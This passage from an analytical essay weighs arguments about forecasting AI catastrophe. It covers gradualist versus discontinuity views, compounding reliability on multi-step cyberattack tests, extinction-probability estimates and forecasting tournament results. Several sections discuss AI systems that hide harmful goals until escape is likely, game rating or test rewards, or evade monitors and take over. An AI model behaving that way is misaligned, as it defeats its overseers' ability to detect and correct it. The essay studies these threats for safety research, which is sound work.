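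Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that their essay made two separate arguments. Their forecast about jobs depends on AI being adopted slowly. Before AI can replace an office worker, a company has to build a suitable product, the employer has to change how the office works, and both have to comply with regulations. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and whether society becomes more resilient.

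They keep the arguments apart because misuse does not require AI to be widely adopted. They accept that an attacker can use a model to cause harm without reorganising a workforce or satisfying a regulator. Cotra had raised the same objection with Narayanan a year earlier, arguing that the first disaster may need only one reckless or malicious user, whereas AI replaces the last worker only when the most cautious employer adopts it. Average adoption across the economy is therefore a poor guide to the risk of misuse.

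Kapoor and Narayanan answer that even a well-equipped attacker has to get past defences, and that society can strengthen these in advance. When the internet let malicious programs spread by themselves, software companies paid people to report weaknesses, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have used the same tools and have had better access to the systems they were testing.

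Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from an AI model still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI, so they are worthwhile even if forecasts of AI risk turn out to be wrong.

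History supports this answer only in part. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that early internet attacks completely upset the balance for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society could absorb those losses, but a pandemic might kill many people before defences caught up. In his 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan thought society was "in a pretty good place" on cybersecurity but in a terrible position on pandemics, even without AI. By 2026, he and Kapoor were warning that AI might upset the balance in cybersecurity again, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

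Defenders also face delays that attackers can avoid. A hospital that wants to use AI to find weaknesses in its network has to buy a product, train its staff and repair systems without interrupting treatment. An attacker can start as soon as a model is available. Slow adoption supports the forecast about jobs, but it weakens the case that there will be time to adapt to misuse, because it delays protection.

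Kapoor and Narayanan recommend public investment. They estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best restricted ones by a few months at most, so limiting access gives defenders only that much extra time. They want governments to use that time to fund security testing for organisations that cannot afford their own, build warning systems and coordinate the agencies involved. They think this would be far less burdensome than controlling who may build or publish AI models. But they describe the policy response so far as "underwhelming" and blame the many points at which American policymaking can stall.

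Their tone has also changed. Narayanan summed up preparations for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track" on a slide in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 presentation to a World Bank conference. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences and say it must become central.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can bring about adaptation at an acceptable cost and should start now. They do not predict that it will happen unaided. The premise that institutions correct failures in time is therefore partly a policy recommendation. A forecaster who accepts their argument can conclude only that the risk is lower if governments invest enough. An overall estimate also requires a judgement about whether governments will do so.

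### What would count against it

When Cotra asked Narayanan why he expected enough warning, he gave three reasons. He thinks progress will be continuous by default, and that people can make it more continuous by choosing what to research and measure. He also argued that without continuity, policymakers would have to take burdensome measures against threats with no observable signs, as if aliens might land tomorrow. This last reason explains why people should want warning signs, but it isn't evidence that there will be any.

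He named observations that would change his mind. The claim that AI must learn slowly from the world would be weaker if developers could train an AI mostly in the laboratory to do a real-world task reliably, such as driving a car or interviewing a client and drafting a legal complaint. A general-purpose assistant that worked well enough within a year or two to send emails and book flights would be "a big shift" for him. On misuse, he would look for signs that greater capability was helping cyberattackers more than defenders. He suggested measuring this through regular contests between automated attackers and automated defenders, because a test of attacking skill alone is weak evidence of who would win.

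Cotra proposed what may be the most useful of these tests for detecting sudden change. She imagined looking inside AI companies and finding that they had begun to let their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. Outsiders could see the change coming only if companies disclosed it, so both favour rules that would make companies more transparent. Narayanan argued that such rules would make change more gradual for everyone else.

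High test scores would not count against Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because it allows for them. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) records what they and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, agreed on. Both groups thought it possible that AI would match or outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that the arrival and use of "strong AGI" within a decade would not be normal. They defined this as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do almost everything people do, faster and more cheaply. For Narayanan and Kapoor, that outcome would mean that their view had failed or was no longer useful, but by then there might be little time left to act.

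An earlier sign would be *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because better technical design cannot remove limits outside the system. Even so, their 2025 guide says that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens, and more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from August 2026 with two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years that would make their supposed limits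 irrelevant. Other critics think that even smooth progress could leave too little time to respond.

The premise that institutions correct failures needs a separate test, because AI could improve slowly and visibly while governments did nothing. If investigators identified the cause of a small disaster and a larger one with the same cause followed, that would be evidence against the premise.

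## The case that a smooth path can outrun its own record

The gradualist argument depends on early failures being informative about later ones. A small disaster helps people prevent a large one only if the two have the same causes. Some of the people most worried about AI accept that progress may be smooth, but they expect early failures to stop being informative once an AI system can overpower the people overseeing it.

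### Before and after

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the argument by dividing the future into two periods. In the first, called Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the second, called After, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers can study a failure in the first period and fix its cause, but a failure in the second may leave nobody to study it.

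Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, objected that AI had so far improved continuously, with no sign of such a divide. Yudkowsky answered in an online discussion in 2025 that a continuous transition between the two periods would still require generalising from one to the other. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes several critics' view that the book relies on a sudden leap in ability. The divide is between systems that would fail if they tried to take over and systems that would succeed, and a very small improvement could carry a system across it.

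*Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the book's online companion, describes the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing such a system to choosing a national dictator. Someone who wanted to give the job to a colleague called Bob could first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so a year of good behaviour there would be weak evidence of how he would behave with an army. Promoting him slowly would not fully solve the problem, because a dishonest Bob who was waiting for the army would behave as well at every stage as an honest one.

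A simple decision rule can turn this kind of smooth change into an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose a system's chance of escaping human control rises by one percentage point a week, and the system makes no attempt until the chance reaches 40%. Its developers see 39 weeks of good behaviour, and any trend they fit to those weeks predicts another good week. They might provoke an earlier attempt by convincing the system that its chance is ten points higher than it is. The system would then act in week 30. The developers would learn a great deal if the attempt failed, but few people would accept a 30% risk of escape to run the experiment.

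Developers could instead build a simulation in which the system seems to have a chance to take over. To trust the result, they would need to know that the system took the simulation for reality and that later systems would reason the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that both assumptions depend on a theory of how AI minds work and change, and that nobody could test this theory under the conditions that matter until a system had a real chance to take over.

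### When ability generalises further than safety training

Soares gave a separate reason to distrust a record of safe behaviour. In a 2022 essay on what he called the "sharp left turn", he argued that an AI system's capabilities may generalise further than the training meant to keep it safe. A system that reasons well about software can use much of the same reasoning in biology or business. Experience also corrects bad reasoning in every field, through failed experiments and lost money, but it does not correct goals this way. A model might, for example, learn to please the people who rate its answers when its developers wanted it to help them. It would get good ratings with either goal until it met a case in which the answer that pleased people did not help them.

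Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and the abilities it produced later helped them build spacecraft. But people did not come to care about leaving as many descendants as possible, and they used the same abilities to invent contraception.

If Soares is right, test scores could keep predicting what new models can do long after safety tests have stopped predicting how they will behave. In that case, a forecaster who extended both trends would correctly predict the abilities that make the models dangerous but be wrong about their behavior.

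Developers already see something similar on a small scale. Light training to raise a score tends to make a model better at the task, but heavy training may lead it to raise the score without doing the task. Barak replies that developers can often trace such behaviour to particular rewards, such as one for passing coding tests. This helps them fix the current model, though finding a cause afterwards is easier than predicting the next failure. The evolutionary analogy is also weaker than it looks, since developers, unlike natural selection, have a goal and can stop to inspect their results. Even the writer Scott Alexander, whose review is quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, pointed readers to Soares's essay because he did not understand why the authors expected an AI to become dangerous too fast for anyone to notice.

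### How smooth inputs give abrupt outcomes

A forecast can also fail even if the system has no hidden goals, because small improvements in the reliability of each step compound over a long task. If a task needs 32 steps in a row and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p³², as shown in the table. The last column assumes that the system notices each failed step and retries it once, which raises the success rate of each step to 1 − (1 − p)².

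| Success rate per try | Whole task, one try per step | Whole task, two tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

With one try per step, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 91% adds only 1.5 percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 20. A tester who records only finished tasks would therefore record almost none during most of this progress. At 80% per step, a system would finish about once in 1,300 attempts. Even at 90%, it would have a 71% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

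The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts and that no earlier model had completed it. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% completion rate would mean a success rate of about 96% per step. But with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate runs from 7% to 65%, or from about 92% to 99% per step. At 92%, the model would have had about an even chance of failing every attempt, and the institute might have concluded that models still could not complete the attack.

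Real steps are unlikely to be independent or equally hard. If a model almost always managed 31 of the steps and managed the other one 30% of the time, it would also finish 30% of its attempts, but without any compounding, and its completion rate would rise only as fast as its success at that one step. Failures can also cluster. If a model made no mistakes in half its attempts and succeeded at only 80% of steps in the other half, it would average 90% per step but finish about half the time instead of 3%. Early mistakes in an attack can also make later steps harder, for instance by setting off an alarm. These cases cannot be told apart by completion rate alone, so the institute's result is consistent with compounding but is not evidence for it.

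Retries matter most, as the last column of the table shows. If a model that succeeds at 90% of steps learns to recover from its mistakes, its completion rate rises from 3% to 72%, although it is no better at any single try. The same issue arises in a dispute about the book's story of an AI takeover. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the story strings together improbable events, so their combined probability must be tiny. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the story prepares backup plans and expects many of its moves to fail, so one failure does not end the attempt. Multiplying the probabilities is right only if each failure is final. How many failures a real attacker could survive depends on how quickly defenders notice and respond.

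Feedback can also make a smooth trend misleading. Suppose each improvement in AI helps developers make a further improvement r times as large. A first improvement of size 1 then leads to a total of 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the total has no limit. Barak points out that even this would take time. If one generation of models took eight months to train, the next four, the next two and so on, the whole sequence would take sixteen months. That rules out an overnight explosion, but it would leave very little time to build a new record.

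Compounding and feedback are easier for a forecaster to handle than concealment. A tester who measures the success rate on each step can see it rise from 90% to 95% and work out how often the system would complete a long task at 98%. Developers can measure how much AI speeds up their research. In both cases, better records would give forecasters most of the warning they would otherwise miss. But if a system behaves well because it is waiting for a chance to cause harm, more observations of the same kind would not help.

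### One critical attempt

Christiano accepts that people get only one critical attempt, but says that Yudkowsky often confuses this with being unable to learn anything beforehand. Space missions show the difference. Steven Adler points out in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing until the spacecraft enters the planet's atmosphere. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its engineers had not anticipated everything it would meet. Other spacecraft have landed safely because engineers understood gravity, heat and parachutes well enough to extrapolate from tests on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with a solid theory sometimes succeed the first time, but they think AI researchers have no comparable theory. The dispute is therefore largely about how well anyone understands AI systems.

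The philosopher William MacAskill expects AI to help supply that understanding. In the review that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes, he argues that people will have AI help in controlling a superintelligence. They will first have to control a system slightly weaker than a human, then use it to help control the next one, and so on, so that each step involves only a small increase in capability. But the risks of the steps can compound. If each of ten handovers had a 95% chance of going well, independently of the others, all ten would go well only about 60% of the time. The odds would be better if people improved their methods between handovers, and worse if one generation passed on an unnoticed flaw.

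Systems of middling ability should also be easier to catch. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that if progress is continuous, some systems will try to deceive people while they are still bad at it. Barak similarly doubts that today's models would be perfect at hiding their intentions, since they are not perfect at anything. Developers also run many copies of a model. If a thousand copies each had a 0.5% chance of giving themselves away, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%. This calculation assumes independence too, but copies of one model share their training, so if one has learned to hide its intentions, the others probably have.

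Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control untrustworthy AI, described a worrying case in which AI systems become able to hide harmful intentions reliably at one level of ability and able to take over at a higher one. Developers could then study only the systems below the first level, but their methods would have to work all the way up to the second. Systems just below the first level would be the most useful to study but also the hardest to catch. The record of observed failures would therefore end well before systems could take over. If systems instead became dangerous before they could hide their intentions well, people would probably see the failures that gradualists expect, although some might be very large.

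Barak thinks it far more likely that failures will be visible and will grow in size. He still thinks things could go badly, because people might see many warnings and fail to act on any of them. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether the record will contain warnings, which is a separate question from whether institutions would respond to them.

### Whether the claim can be tested

Critics object that anyone who says "AI is different" can dismiss any evidence. They point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, and are told that AI is unlike past technologies. They cite success in controlling today's models, and are told that those models are not superintelligent. They name practical obstacles to a takeover, and are told that a clever enough system would get round them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that aims to automate work with AI, complain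 that they cannot find a standard argument to answer, and treat the book as the nearest thing to one.

Another version of the objection starts from how poorly people explain the past. Historians still argue about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to national income, even though both groups have ample records. A forecast about machines nobody has built, deduced from the concept of intelligence, should be even less reliable.

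*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argues that a takeover through deception depends on several assumptions, each of which would have to be much more than 90% likely to make disaster nearly certain. This is a good reason to doubt confident predictions of doom, but it doesn't make the historical record any more informative. Saying that a new kind of system will behave like its predecessors is also a prediction, and a forecaster who always makes it can never predict a change larger than any before. Electricity and television had no means of replacing all mental work, so their history is weak evidence about a technology that might.

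A period without failures is particularly hard to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a model has harmful hidden goals, and that a model without them would certainly pass the developer's tests. If a harmful model would pass half the time, a pass lowers the chance that this one is harmful to a third. If a harmful model would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 49%. The chance falls in both cases, so anyone who treats good behaviour as a sign of danger has to explain why a safe model would be less likely to pass than a harmful one.

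Testing Yudkowsky's position requires an estimate of how likely concealment is, and at what level of ability. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who also works on controlling AI, pressed him on a related claim, which Shlegeris understood to be that some crucial phenomena would not appear in weaker models even if people looked harder for them. A forecaster can check a claim like that if its supporters name the phenomena, the level of ability at which they expect them to begin, and how far that is below the dangerous level.

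Developers could test Soares's claim by taking the safety training and monitoring they designed for one generation of models and applying them unchanged to the next few. If capabilities generalise further, the later models should do well on unfamiliar tasks while the safeguards fail increasingly often on those tasks. If the safeguards held up over several generations, the claim would lose support. Soares could still answer that the divergence starts later, but he would then have to say roughly when.

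One participant in the 2025 discussion proposed other tests, either failure rates close to zero on today's safety tests or a complete human explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by current standards, works. He said either result would make him more hopeful but probably wouldn't change his overall view. One of Barak's co-authors on a study of deceptive models warned against relying on the failure rates, because developers can train a model not to show the misbehaviour they have observed without removing its cause, and the falling rate would then look like progress.

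Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made a prediction that people could check before it was too late. He expected progress to be fairly continuous but fast, so he did not expect incidents in which an AI system schemes against its developer, takes over a data centre or wins the trust of the company's leaders, and does further harm before people catch it and shut it down. If such incidents happened repeatedly, he said, people would have several chances to learn how to control systems that powerful.

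## The case that no probability can be justified

Kokotajlo's prediction concerns incidents that people could observe and count. A forecast of human extinction is harder to check because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that governments should not base decisions on such forecasts. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when such estimates had become a regular part of public debate. Some people who give these estimates have similar doubts. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called a 10% risk "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

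Narayanan and Kapoor accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or a guide to private decisions, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They also think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

Critics who think no probability can be justified say a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic: counting similar past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

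Car insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past cases. The estimate might change by 20% depending on which other drivers they use for comparison, which they can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate this way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept Tetlock's point that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider extinction from AI far more unusual than any of his examples, such as a Greek exit from the euro. They argue that extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and past accidents provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

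Freitas-Groff's priors ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which supports the view that no probability can be justified, since no insurer could set a price from such a range. But his comparisons can still make it more or less credible that intelligent agents tend to displace others, even if they don't yield a probability that a government could use.

A theory can support extrapolation beyond the historical record, as it does for asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from their energy and frequency to impacts larger than any on record. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. These extrapolations go far beyond the data, but the same physics governs small and large impacts. AI forecasters have no such theory. Some have tried to use the computing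 power of the human brain to deduce when AI will match people, but that requires shaky assumptions and does not address whether people would lose control of AI.

A reader of the essay pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI risk comes entirely from human activity, and companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want that, so it is unclear what "no intervention" would mean. A government can't learn from a 5% estimate how much of that risk a new law would remove.

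That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. The median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. In the forecasters' written reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, forecasters suggested that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

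They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside biases in the other direction because they think anyone who wants restrictive policies has the burden of proof.

### Whether a track record would help

A forecaster who cannot explain a probability might still earn trust by forecasting other events accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that such a track record cannot justify trust in forecasts of tail events. One forecaster always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the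 probability given to what actually happened, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would take about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating tail risks.

This conclusion goes too far. The test needs so many questions mainly because the forecasters answer different ones, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. A tester could use even fewer by looking only at the second forecaster's 1% forecasts. If those events had a probability of one in a million, almost certainly none of the first 300 would happen, which by the rule of three would already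 be evidence that 1% was too high.

A tester can therefore detect the habit wherever there are many rare events to forecast. It is harder to show that skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting extinction from AI, and this is another form of the missing reference class problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. If a forecaster thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the right figure is 0.01% and a one-in-four chance that it is 4%, the answer with the best expected score is the mean, about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median, here 0.01%, may be closer to what the forecaster believes. But an insurer with the same beliefs who charged for a risk of 0.01% would expect to lose money, so the scoring rule is not the only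 reason to give the higher answer.

### Explaining a policy to the people who pay for it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that it should not limit their freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. The affected companies and researchers could ask why, and the government could not answer them if its forecasters could not explain their forecasts.

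They also worry about what governments might do with the numbers. If a catastrophe would kill billions of people, even a 1% risk multiplied by the loss could justify halting AI development. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, almost any probability above zero could justify almost any policy. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is.

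### How much depends on the definition

A probability also means little until someone defines the event. On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little bearing on policy under this definition.

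The definition of catastrophe matters just as much in the MIT and University of Queensland study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 of 24 types of AI risk reached at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Each rater divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause over the next five years.

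The scale covered ten areas of harm:

- physical harm
- damage to infrastructure
- damage to property
- financial loss
- environmental damage
- toxic or malicious content
- unequal treatment
- human and civil rights
- democratic norms
- privacy

The researchers counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Permanent authoritarian rule, for instance, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

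The experts' mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, assuming that organisations and governments carried on as before. Both fell to 12% when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions. Participants in forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The difference in definition explains only part of the gap, because different people answered. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that worried experts may be more likely to volunteer.

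The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel provides a cleaner comparison, because the same panel estimated probabilities under two definitions of catastrophe. Its median probability for 2050 was 31 times as high when the threshold was 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage as when it was the death of a tenth of humanity.

According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That seems reasonable for a million deaths, but less obviously so for a loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output. The study also does not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which the researchers did not ask about and warn against inferring. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If the same underlying conditions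 caused all of them, it might be little higher than the 21.5% for the most likely one.

### Deciding without an agreed number

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's position can reply that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a measure costs C and would cut the probability of a disaster costing L by a fraction r. The measure is worthwhile on an ordinary cost-benefit test if the disaster's probability is above C/(rL). The table applies this test to three imaginary measures that would each halve the probability of a $10 trillion disaster. The last column assumes that credible estimates of the probability run from 0.01% to 12%.

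| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if the probability is above | Verdict across the range |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.002% | Always worthwhile |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | Depends on the estimate |
| $1 trillion | 20% | Never worthwhile |

A government that rejects the $10 billion measure because of its cost is acting as if the probability were below 0.2%, even if no official has stated that number. It could also reject the measure because it doubts the measure would work or values the freedom it would take away. Those are good reasons, but they are separate from the claim that nobody can estimate the risk.

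The table also shows that some decisions can be made even when the range of probabilities is very wide. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Here, that is close to choosing the cheapest measure. Another reader of their essay replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. The cheapest measure would help in that case too, but it may be far too little if the probability is really 12%.

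The same reader noticed a tension between Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction and their view that nobody can estimate that risk reliably. The objection has some force, but a comparison can be easier to defend than an absolute figure. A doctor can know that smoking raises a patient's risk of a disease without knowing how high the risk is.

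### Writing scenarios first and pricing them later

Planners can also start with what might happen and leave the probabilities until later. Harford retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Even with a perfect forecast of demand, they would not have known what to build.

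*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine scenarios with probabilities. The method is modelled on a US government programme for terrorism insurance, which sends insurers detailed descriptions of attacks that have never happened. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium-137 over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Insurers have to estimate their losses from a description that specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

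For AI, an agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit organisation, would write the scenarios. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars. A separate community of underwriters, who price risks, would estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The agency would combine their estimates with those for events that had already happened, publish the scenario with the result, and then write another scenario.

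The total is calculated by multiplying each scenario's frequency by its average loss and adding the results. For example, an attack that underwriters expect once in 200 years, at a cost of $40 billion, adds $200 million a year. An analyst who counted only past events would add nothing for it. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst past event.

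The proposal separates writing the scenarios from estimating their frequency because writers who are anxious about AI may exaggerate the danger. Underwriters who did not write a scenario can treat it sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero. This works only if the underwriters are calmer or better informed than the writers. In the proposal's mathematical model, the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. It seems at least as likely that their errors would grow, since insurers know much more about local disasters than about global ones.

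The method would partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation, because critics could read a published scenario and dispute a particular step. But the frequency would still come from judgement, with no real events to correct it against. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that analysts who have quantified many scenarios may become overconfident about those that nobody has imagined.

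### What risk modellers have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to list the obstacles to this kind of work. The most basic is validation. Modellers can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to help prevent the events that would supply them. A model also includes only the scenarios someone thought to write, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. Such a total is good enough for comparing defences but not for declaring a system safe.

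Most models also assume that the steps of a scenario are independent, although the same underlying ability may determine the outcome of several steps. Modelling these dependencies quickly becomes unwieldy, because ten quantities form 45 pairs. The models are mostly static, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other.

Workshop participants could not settle who should supply the estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, and it is unclear whether superforecasters can judge such technical questions. Some researchers use AI models as simulated experts, and so rely on the same kind of system whose risks they are trying to estimate.

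These experts broadly favour quantitative models, so their list supports Narayanan and Kapoor more strongly than the same list from opponents would. But they also give a reason to keep modelling, which is that two models can give very different estimates of the expected damage and still rank the same defences in the same order. Researchers can also test parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a set task and comparing the result with the model's estimate.

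### How much of the argument survives

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has a validated method for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. A government that defended a costly restriction by citing the median estimate from a survey of experts would be claiming knowledge that those experts do not have. Their argument is much weaker against estimates for single steps towards a disaster, which experiments can sometimes check, and against comparisons between policies.

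The argument also gives no reason to prefer inaction. A government that allows the release of an AI system owes an explanation to someone injured in an attack the system assisted, as much as it owes one to a company whose product it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because they are especially concerned about limits on freedom. This is a political principle, and someone who cares more about protection could accept everything they say about probabilities and still favour restrictions.

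## How forecasts fared as AI advanced

The milestone forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor accept have now produced enough results to judge how well forecasters have extrapolated AI's abilities. These results do not settle whether the most accurate forecasters also deserve trust about catastrophe.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, the answers were known for 38 of the questions, which concerned AI, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

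| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did much better on these four questions, but across all 38 the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the experts expected faster progress in other technologies too. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. A general expectation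 of rapid progress would explain both their success on AI and their failure on climate technology, even if they had no special insight into AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it showed no sign of beating the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. That kind of success can be misleading, because if a sudden break has a 5% chance each year, a formula that never predicts one still has a 60% chance of a perfect record over ten years.

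### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A later survey asked 421 people to forecast AI progress a year ahead. The respondents had closer ties to AI than most of the public, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
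|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
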